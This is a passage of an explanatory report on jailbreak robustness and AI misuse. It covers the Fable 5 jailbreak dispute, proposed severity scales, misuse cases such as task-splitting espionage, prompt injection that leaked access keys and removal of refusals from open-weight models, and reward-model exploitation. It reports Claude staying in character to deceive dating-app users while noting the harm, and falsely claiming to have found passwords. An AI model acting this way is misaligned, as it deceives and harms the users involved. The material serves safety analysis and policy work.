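According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested on writing the exploit code could do so, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

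These results are the core of Anthropic's defence, and Anthropic is their only source. In its only public comment, quoted by Financial Express, Amazon said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Anthropic doesn't explain in its post how it prompted the other models, which matters because a flaw is much easier to find once someone knows where to look.

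Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing by the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff. FAR.AI found none with its prepared attacks in July, which gives the claim some outside support. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted export controls, but Anthropic is the source for their verdict.

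The government has published much less. Anthropic says the directive gave no details of the security concern, and *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department never explained it. The fullest public statement came from David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". Sacks thought that calling the jailbreak minor was inconsistent with Anthropic's reputation for safety. This criticism of Anthropic's conduct doesn't establish what an attacker could have done with the jailbreak.

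The two sides' accounts of the warning also differ. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier notice of a national security threat. Both could be true if the 90 minutes ran from a final demand and officials had discussed the jailbreak in earlier calls without calling it a national security threat.

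Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. If true, this would have made the jailbreak more urgent. The basis for the suspicion is unknown, and Anthropic says officials never mentioned the suspicion in their conversations.

Amazon's motives are unclear. According to IBTimes UK, it is Anthropic's largest investor, with $13 billion committed, as well as its main cloud provider and a competitor. With so much invested, Amazon had a lot to lose from the suspension, which is some reason to think its concern was sincere. It is also unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request.

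The public evidence favors Anthropic's view of this finding. Anthropic named models that could do the same work, a claim government testers could check, and the government lifted the controls after a narrow repair. But officials reasonably worried that a small bypass discovered within two days of launch might be the first sign of a larger one, and the finding alone doesn't settle that. Fable 5's safeguards were all that separated its users from the abilities of Mythos 5.

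Anthropic replied that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. The launch of GPT-5.6 supports this. OpenAI released it eight days after Fable 5 returned, even though UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, not just narrow ones.

### One software flaw, four kinds of request

Such disputes are likely in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A user working on a single flaw in a program can move through all four of Anthropic's categories of use.

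| Task | Category | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a flaw that someone has already identified | Benign | Allow |
| Find a flaw that other available models or tools can find | Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Find a flaw that other widely available models would miss, or write code that exploits one | High-risk dual use | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
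| Build ransomware or other malware around the flaw | Prohibited | Block |

A request to check a program for flaws could belong to any of the first three rows, depending on what the model finds, so a classifier can't categorize it from the request alone. Classifying the answer also requires determining whether some other model would have found the same flaw, and that may change when a new model is released.

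Intent is no easier to establish, because the text of a request can't prove that a security tester has permission to break into a network. Even the prohibited category includes things that defenders regularly practise, such as evading detection and removing data from a network. Anthropic acknowledges this but prohibits help with both because they are so common in real attacks.

A company could avoid these judgements by blocking all work on vulnerabilities, but defenders would then lose a tool for repairing their own software. Anthropic cites the long-held view among security specialists that publishing flaws responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, so it tries to let people search for ordinary flaws. It tries to block them from producing exploits automatically, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a security update.

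Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding doesn't fully fit its own risk categories. The vulnerabilities belong in the low-risk category if other models could find them. The code showing how to exploit one of them looks like exploit development, which Anthropic lists as high-risk and intends to block. Yet Anthropic's post on the episode describes everything the technique unlocked as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Defenders do write such code to prove that a flaw is real, and it may be far from a usable weapon. But the published list doesn't distinguish demonstrations from weapons, so the government had more to complain about than Anthropic's summary suggests.

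### What the repair cost

Anthropic trained a classifier to get Fable 5 back on sale. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure doesn't predict how well the classifier would work against someone who knew about it and changed the technique to avoid it.

The downside was more false alarms for honest programmers. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, but even a small one would be noticeable. If a programmer's tools send 200 requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags one more request in every thousand, the programmer is interrupted about one extra time per working week.

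How much the public benefited from the repair depends on whose account is right. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could do the same work according to Anthropic's own tests. If those tests are sound, the repair mostly changed which Claude model handled the requests. It improved security only if the technique could have unlocked something Opus 4.8 can't do.

In the settlement, Anthropic also agreed to give government officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that the company would "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result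 a "fragile truce". None of these promises defines how bad a jailbreak must be before the government can act again.

### A scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for that purpose, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the model for it, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to repair first. The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

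- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. It gets the top score of 4 if the model's output is as good as an expert's, or speeds experts up significantly, and could have severe consequences. The score is lower if most of the output is useless and only an expert could pick out the rest.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
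- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once he has it.
- Discoverability is how easily he could get the technique in the first place. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted person found it and has kept it confidential.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Assessors may not lower the provisional level, but they may raise it, for example because the company has no quick repair or because the jailbreak could be combined with another one. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

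Adding the scores together can understate how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis, although the first might make a skilled attacker far more dangerous and the second might be a nuisance. The assessor can correct for this by raising the level, but then the result depends more on judgement than on the scores.

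### How Log4Shell would score, then and now

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in a logging component used by a vast number of programs. It let attackers take over the computers running those programs. Anthropic imagines someone at that time jailbreaking an AI model and getting it to find the flaw when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker could have broken into computers all over the world that nobody knew to protect.

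Suppose the technique worked only on Log4Shell and had taken months of secret work to develop. Breadth and discoverability would both score 0, which would limit the total. An assessor could still raise the level, because Anthropic's first example of a reason to do so is a new, critical flaw in widely used software.

A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today is CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is therefore 0. The same output would have scored higher before scanners could detect the flaw. Today the jailbreak would remain CJS-0 even if the technique were widely available online and worked for beginners on the first try.

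That makes sense for the output, but it may underrate the technique. Someone who wants to demonstrate a jailbreak without creating a new danger will tend to try it on known flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws it saw in the June demonstration were minor and already known. An assessor who scored only that demonstration would give it 0 for capability gain, even if the technique could also find unknown flaws. To score the technique fairly, someone has to try it on harder targets, which takes time and access to the model.

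Public tools are also improving quickly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI could build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu's, but CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

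A jailbreak that let Fable 5 build the same exploits would therefore have a smaller capability gain in October than in June, even if Fable 5 had not changed. This is right if the score is meant to measure how much worse off the jailbreak makes the world. But it makes the scale a poor measure of whether safeguards work, since a company's scores could improve while its safeguards got worse. It also means the least careful developer sets the baseline for all the others.

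### Who should do the scoring?

Anthropic drafted this scale within weeks of a dispute in which it had argued that a jailbreak of its own model was minor. By its account, the June jailbreak provided no capability gain, so it would have scored CJS-0 even though it led to a worldwide suspension. The rule against lowering a score doesn't stop a developer from underrating jailbreaks of its own models, because a zero for capability gain ends the scoring before the rule applies.

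The four axes can still be sound despite the conflict of interest, and they would have narrowed the argument in June. Officials and Anthropic could have concentrated on what other models could do, which outside testers can determine by experiment. The scale would be much more credible if CAISI or another independent body scored capability gain and published its reasons.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It would have US science, defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months, with required safeguards for each level. These levels would apply to models, so officials would still need a way to rate individual jailbreaks.

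Other approaches count things that Anthropic's draft leaves out. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a jailbreak partly on how many models and companies it affects. Anthropic's breadth axis counts only tasks, so a technique doesn't score higher for defeating ten companies' models, even though that gives an attacker more models to use. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft would judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorized access to a system. That works well for an investigation afterwards, but a company deciding whether to withdraw a model can't wait for the consequences.

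The main industry response came in November, when the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes the organization as an industry-supported non-profit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The framework uses nearly the same four axes as Anthropic's draft and also compares jailbreaks with the tools available at the time. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two documents "strikingly similar", though it could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to the Forum's.

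The Forum scores each axis from 0 to 3. Two axes measure how serious the jailbreak is, and two measure how likely people are to find and use it. The Forum stresses that a 0 doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and leaves such cases to a company's ordinary policies. Capability gain again limits the final rating. Tom's Hardware describes a 0 on that axis as no improvement on existing tools, and a 3 as a jailbroken model that performs like one with no safeguards. A complete jailbreak of a weak model seems to fit both descriptions.

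The axis for ease of discovery may also make some jailbreaks look harder to find than they are. A jailbreak scores 0 if finding it took privileged access, such as a special account for an authorized tester. UK AISI had this kind of access when it broke GPT-5.6's safeguards, so its jailbreaks might rate as hard to find. That rating would be accurate if outsiders couldn't find them without the same access, but nobody can be sure of this until an outsider has tried.

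The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari mentions a government that has adopted it.

### Reporting a jailbreak

People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. In the June episode, by contrast, Anthropic had only verbal evidence from the government on the day of the order, and was working from a report it believed to be the basis of the directive.

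Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also exchange collections of jailbreaks and information about vulnerabilities, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. This helps because a jailbreak found on one company's model may work on another's. But the Forum's six members don't include Zhipu or xAI, the maker of Grok, which had the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's comparison.

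AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that these arrangements are inadequate, and notes that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Reporting a jailbreak to only one company may leave the others exposed, while publishing it warns them all but also helps attackers. Anthropic's scale reflects part of this dilemma, since a jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability while a trusted finder keeps it confidential and gets the full score once it is public. The overall score can therefore rise suddenly, and a company that delayed a fix because the rating was low would then have to rush it.

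## Which kinds of misuse does robustness not prevent?

Even a model that nobody could jailbreak would not prevent much of the misuse of AI. Some attackers run a copy of a model with the safeguards removed, so they have nothing to jailbreak. Others send a guarded model only requests that it is supposed to answer. Developers' threat reports describe many cases of this second kind, though developers can report only the misuse they notice.

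### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without the developer's classifiers, logs or account bans. The main safeguard that comes with it is refusal training, and a little more training removes that. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI measured how much difference this makes by comparing Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with versions whose refusals they had removed.

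Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons. After their refusals were removed, the rate rose to as much as 95%. One removal method used 51 training examples and made the models noticeably worse at ordinary trivia questions. Another required no training and left the models about as good at trivia as before. Neither method had much effect on scores in a multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons, so the refusal training had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

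Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how dangerous a model is in practice by multiplying its test score by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the test questions correctly and the largest about 85%. If both complied with 5% of dangerous requests, they would score about 0.03 and 0.04, and a tester would see little difference between them. At 95% compliance, they would score 0.52 and 0.81. The "safety gap" between a model with safeguards and the same model with them removed therefore grows with the size of the model, and testers who examine only the version with safeguards will miss it.

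This is a crude measure. The test has four options per question, so a model that guessed at random and never refused would score 0.25. The test questions are also harmless, and a model may do worse on the dangerous questions they stand in for. But developers need the before-and-after comparison before they release a model, and few publish it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model known to have come with results from harmful retraining done before its release.

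Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive retraining. One approach adapts adversarial training so that the simulated attacker changes the model's parameters instead of its input. This approach has had the same problem as the image defences. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes recent defences as brittle and notes that their threat model left out known attacks that need no retraining.

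Defences are also hard to compare, because each team picks its own attacks and its own measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis and offers a common test that runs nine attacks on each of 21 open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that tamper-resistant training is promising but has so far been hard to make robust. For now, a developer who releases a model's parameters should assume that someone will remove its refusals.

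### How far ahead are closed models?

O'Gara's case for robustness assumed that closed models have more dangerous abilities than open-weight ones. They probably still do, but their lead is short. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July, UK AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

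If a closed model first becomes able to help with some kind of attack in January and open-weight models catch up in May, perfect safeguards on the closed model would keep that help from attackers for four months. After that, attackers could download an open-weight model with the same ability, even if the company kept guarding its own. O'Gara's assumption therefore holds only for the newest abilities, which open-weight models don't yet have.

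So robustness gives defenders time, and how much that helps depends on what they can do with it. A software company can fix a lot of flaws in four months, but a country can hardly develop and stockpile a vaccine in that time. A short delay therefore does much less good in biology, unless something else keeps open-weight models from catching up.

The averages could mislead in either direction because Epoch AI's index measures general capability. A model may be further behind in virology than in mathematics, or its developer may have deliberately left virology out. Cybersecurity gives less reason for reassurance, since the open-weight GLM-5.3 can already build complete exploits.

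In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, Greenblatt proposes withholding the parameters of any model that makes bioweapons substantially easier to build, at least until defences against such weapons are strong enough or other steps in making them are hard enough. The main reason to decide this beforehand is that, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, a developer cannot undo a release that turns out to cause severe harm.

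### Stolen and copied models

Someone who steals a closed model's parameters can remove its refusals at leisure, just like someone who downloads an open-weight model, and the company can't ban them. Only the company's security can prevent the theft, and it may not be enough against a determined state, as Anthropic admits for Mythos 5.

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its parameters, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and it is a normal technique when the model's owner agrees. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese AI labs of doing it covertly. The largest campaign, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic moved to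 a second pool. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its figures deserve some caution.

A model copied through distillation does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. A classifier that blocks dangerous answers does little to prevent this, because the copier is mostly collecting harmless ones. If Anthropic is right about the scale, distillation is also one reason the lag is so short, and stopping it would make robust safeguards on closed models more useful.

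Robustness does help in two cases. The copiers particularly want Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to hide. One lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting it, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. The lab was searching for a jailbreak, and fewer tricks would have worked on a more robust model. In the other case, a Russian-speaking criminal group used prompt injection to make an AI vendor's automated testing system reveal its access keys, then looked for a way into an unreleased Claude model but never found one.

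### Harmful projects in innocent-looking pieces

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of a divided project. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people approved the main steps.

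Besides splitting up the work, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was taking part in defensive tests. A model that was harder to fool might have refused at that point, so better robustness could have slowed the group down. But real security firms give Claude the same tasks with the same explanation, so it could not simply refuse every such request.

The group's sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection in mid-September 2025. By then, a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic spent another ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the full delay in stopping it is unknown. Claude caused the attackers some trouble by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work, but such errors aren't a reliable safeguard.

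According to Anthropic, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding its purpose and spreading the work over many sessions. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

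In both cases the harm came from combining the pieces, so a model could judge each one perfectly and still miss it. Monitoring whole accounts caught both groups, but it can only detect activity that the company has records of. One platform in Anthropic's report, which served virologists in countries where Claude is not available, passed refused requests to a competitor's model and sent its traffic through a service that keeps no data, so no single company could see the whole project.

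### Requests that break no rule

Some harmful work consists of requests that the developer means to allow, so the user doesn't need to disguise them. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to draft price enquiries and tender documents for goods that Anthropic believes were going to the Russian government and defence industry. The requests were, in Anthropic's words, "individually mundane", and were objectionable because of who the goods were for.

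Fraud can also look like ordinary use. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played many of the people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these invented characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who believed everyone on the apps was human. Claude's instructions read like those of any companion or role-play app, and the conversations did not show that users were being deceived or how the studio made money. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but continued, so better training might have helped a little.

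The hardest cases are in biology. Anthropic describes five research efforts that could have supported biological weapons, but says it isn't claiming the scientists meant any harm. The classifiers worked in two of these cases. In one, they blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. In the other, they limited a bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help, though over weeks and thousands of messages.

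In the other three cases, Claude helped largely unhindered. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour, on how smallpox-like viruses evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Two other researchers were redesigning toxins, mostly for medical purposes, judging from the text. Anthropic says the classifier allowed the toxin work by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons.

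Greater robustness would not change these results, because nobody bypassed a safeguard. A more accurate classifier also could not tell an honest request from a dishonest one when both contain the same words. The company can only block both, allow both, or find out more about who is asking.

### How much do developers catch, and how late?

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them using both automated safeguards and human investigators. Nobody knows how many accounts it missed, so the share of misuse it caught is unknown.

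Individual cases suggest that detection often comes after some of the damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was already selling AI-written ransomware. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacker used other customers' stolen access keys to attack European political organizations for a month, and took about 140,000 records from one organization, some of which listed people's political opinions. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they probably make detection look slower than it usually is. Including the cases it never found would make detection look worse.

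Stolen keys also weaken the threat of a ban. The attacker's traffic looks to the developer like an honest customer's, and the attacker loses nothing of his own when the developer cancels the key. Even a ban on the right accounts may not last. Anthropic shut down the virologists' platform in May 2026, and its operator was back within days. Greenblatt's plan relies on bans holding, and this case suggests they may not hold against organized groups, at least without the strict identity checks he wanted.

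Anthropic found no misuse of Fable 5 or the Mythos models in the period up to August 2026, apart from one distillation case, and it credits their stronger safeguards. That may well be right, but Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about nine weeks of that period, and criminals could still use Anthropic's older models.

### Misuse by those who control the model

Jailbreak resistance makes it harder for users to get around the developer's rules. It doesn't stop the developer's own leaders from using the model for harm, because they can change the rules. Less guarded versions of leading models already exist for legitimate purposes, such as testing. An executive who wanted help with fraud, or with seizing political power, could ask for one.

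Robust refusals might still hinder an executive who wants to misuse his own company's model. If the company gave its executives only the guarded model and required several people to approve access to any other, he would have to involve colleagues who might object. If he could jailbreak the guarded model, he wouldn't have to ask them. The approval rule is the real constraint, and robustness matters here only because it blocks one way around that rule.

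Governments present a similar problem. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that three accounts aligned with a Chinese municipal security service used Claude for surveillance and for repression of people abroad, and that an Iranian user designed software for a domestic mass-surveillance system. Anthropic could remove these users because they depended on its model, but a state with a capable model of its own does not need Claude. One China-based user, who was building software to plan attacks on air defences, was already running a second model on an internal network alongside Claude.

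Laws, courts, and oversight inside companies are the usual checks on this kind of power, and research on adversarial examples adds little to them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model can't reveal information it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents about hazardous biology. The filter that used the least computation was a list of keywords. A two-stage version sent any document with at least two of the keywords to a small classifier, which kept or dropped it. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the models trained on filtered data did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

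The filtered models held up far better under attack than refusal training does. Earlier safeguards tended to fail within a few hundred steps of harmful retraining, and often within a few dozen. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, though that is only about 0.05% of the amount of text in their original training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker would also need to collect the right text, which is probably the harder part for a novice.

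The test models were small. Even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the biology test, where guessing gives 25%, so filtering had much less to prevent than it would in a model like the largest Llama. A more capable model might also infer some of the missing material from the ordinary biology that filtering leaves in.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using the missing information when someone supplies it, a limit that matters more as models gain search tools. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers helped with this, so the two methods complement each other. None of their defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

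Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result as filtering with fewer resources, by training a finished model to forget, but it has worked much less well. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, unlearning tends to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods. At present, it is better to think of unlearning as another form of refusal training than as a substitute for filtering.

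Filtering the training data can partly make up for the robustness that developers cannot give an open-weight model. For a closed model, it adds a layer of protection by making a successful jailbreak less useful to the attacker. Filtering is better suited to biology than to hacking, because hacking draws on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

### Vetting the user

Virologists who need what a filter or classifier withholds could use a separate service for vetted customers, as Greenblatt proposes. After its five biology cases, Anthropic concluded that such a service is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. Vetting lets a company consider an applicant's employer, laboratory record and past use, which a classifier can't detect in a single request.

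Vetting doesn't remove the need for robustness. If people can jailbreak the public model into giving the answers reserved for vetted users, they have no reason to apply for vetting. Vetting also doesn't reliably reveal intent. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a scientist could pass an interview without lying. Vetting would work better against the lone novice Greenblatt worries about, because the novice has no laboratory or employer to name.

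Criminals have also found ways past identity checks. One group in Anthropic's report lured people into completing real identity checks for an online service and then took over the verified sessions. Vetting therefore has to include monitoring how customers use their access after approval.

### Defences outside the model

Anderljung and Hazell prefer measures that deal with the harm itself, when those are enough. These measures work whichever model the attacker used, including an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

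Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and check who is buying. A novice may learn from a jailbroken model what to order, but still has to get it. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports putting obstacles at the physical stage, because even with unguarded 2025 models, novices rarely managed the laboratory work. DNA screening is weaker against professionals. The bird-flu researcher's group probably had virus samples already, and a redesigned toxin may not resemble anything on a list of known threats.

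In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to fix flaws before attackers use them. A patch protects a computer against every attacker who relied on that flaw, with or without AI. But it has to be installed quickly, because the criminals in Anthropic's report raced to exploit published flaws on unpatched machines. Patching also wouldn't have stopped most of the break-ins by one large extortion network, because those began with stolen passwords and access keys. Detecting malicious software is also becoming less reliable. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products recognized its tools and rebuild any that were detected.

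Robustness complements patching more than it complements DNA screening. While the strongest hacking abilities exist only in well-guarded closed models, defenders can use those models to find and repair flaws first. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers get the same help and can exploit any flaws still unrepaired.

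## Does robustness also help against misaligned AI?

Robustness might also help when the AI system itself has the wrong aims, but the case for this is less direct than the case for defending against human attackers, and it rests on older experiments. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research sees three uses for robustness. It can protect AI systems from human attackers and from other AI systems, for instance when a company uses a weaker model it trusts to check a stronger one it doesn't trust. Adversarial training might also make a model less likely to do something catastrophic itself.

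Redwood Research had the last of these in mind when it tried to build a system that wrote stories in which no character was injured. FAR.AI has also proposed using robustness to protect the helper models that developers use to train other models, but Shlegeris thinks this is mistaken.

### Redwood's attempt at near-perfect reliability

Redwood wanted to find out whether adversarial training could almost completely eliminate one kind of failure. It used injuries in fan fiction as a stand-in for catastrophes. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, says in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) that the task was simple but resembled the alignment problems his team expected in future systems. Injury, like catastrophe, is hard to define formally, and the team wanted to avoid even a single failure.

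Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, had a language model read three sentences of a story and suggest a fourth. A classifier then estimated the probability that someone was injured in the new sentence, and the system discarded the sentence if the estimate was too high. The team trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, then attacked it in three rounds, adding the successful attacks to its training data. In the first round contractors wrote attacks by hand, in the second a language model paraphrased those attacks, and in the third contractors used a tool that suggested which words to change.

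The training roughly doubled the time an attack took. Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 to fool the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. But an extra 13 to 24 minutes would not stop someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

The classifier did not measurably improve on ordinary text. Among about 100,000 randomly drawn snippets, 2,447 described injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. Failures were so rare that the test could hardly have detected an improvement. Redwood would have needed roughly two million labelled snippets to show reliably that training had halved the failure rate.

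Much of both classifiers' reliability came from a strict threshold. The system discarded any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of describing an injury, which removed about a quarter of the harmless ones. This did little harm, because the language model could always suggest another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A company can't reject its customers' harmless questions this often, as Anthropic found with the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

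Four months after the paper, Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the team "fell well short" of its target, and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. He thought some of the failure came from avoidable mistakes. Redwood had asked the contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they wrote mostly borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team also updated the classifier only once during the last round, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. He therefore did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training can't work.

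The task was also a poor stand-in for misalignment. In one successful attack, a character is told to look at his hand, asks what about it, and hears "It's your only one!" A classifier that misses the implied injury has failed to understand the story, whereas a misaligned system would understand the harm and cause it anyway. A larger model would probably do better at Redwood's task without being any better aligned. Ziegler therefore wanted future experiments to use harms that take skill to cause, so that a model could avoid them by not attempting them.

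### How a weak helper can spoil training

FAR.AI's argument, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, concerns the way developers teach a model what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the usual method when the essay appeared in 2023, this works as follows:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model, the helper, to predict these choices, because people can't rate every answer.
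3. The main model writes answers, and the reward model scores them.
4. The training procedure changes the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose the reward model correctly scores 9,999 possible answers between 0 and 10, but gives one piece of gibberish a score of 50. A developer who checks 100 answers at random has a 99% chance of missing the mistake. But training in step 4 favours whatever scores highest, so once the main model produces the gibberish, it will learn to do so more often. Training therefore acts like a chosen attack rather than random noise, although no person chooses the gibberish.

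Real reward models do give high scores to some gibberish, so developers usually penalize the main model for moving too far from its starting point. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(y)\,]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward model's score for an answer *y*, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model it started from. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far π's answers have shifted from π₀'s, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the starting model would have written the gibberish once in a million answers, the penalty for a model that always writes it is 13.8 × β. With β at 1, gibberish still scores about 36 after the penalty, far more than any honest answer. With β at 5, it scores −19, and the model no longer gains by writing it. But an excellent answer that was equally rare at the start would then score −59, so the same penalty also stops the model from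 learning to give that answer every time.

Other training methods also rely on helpers. FAR.AI rated the risk for five of them and says its ratings are subjective. In the table, "incentive" means how strongly the method rewards the main model for exploiting the helper's errors.

| What the helper does | Main model's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
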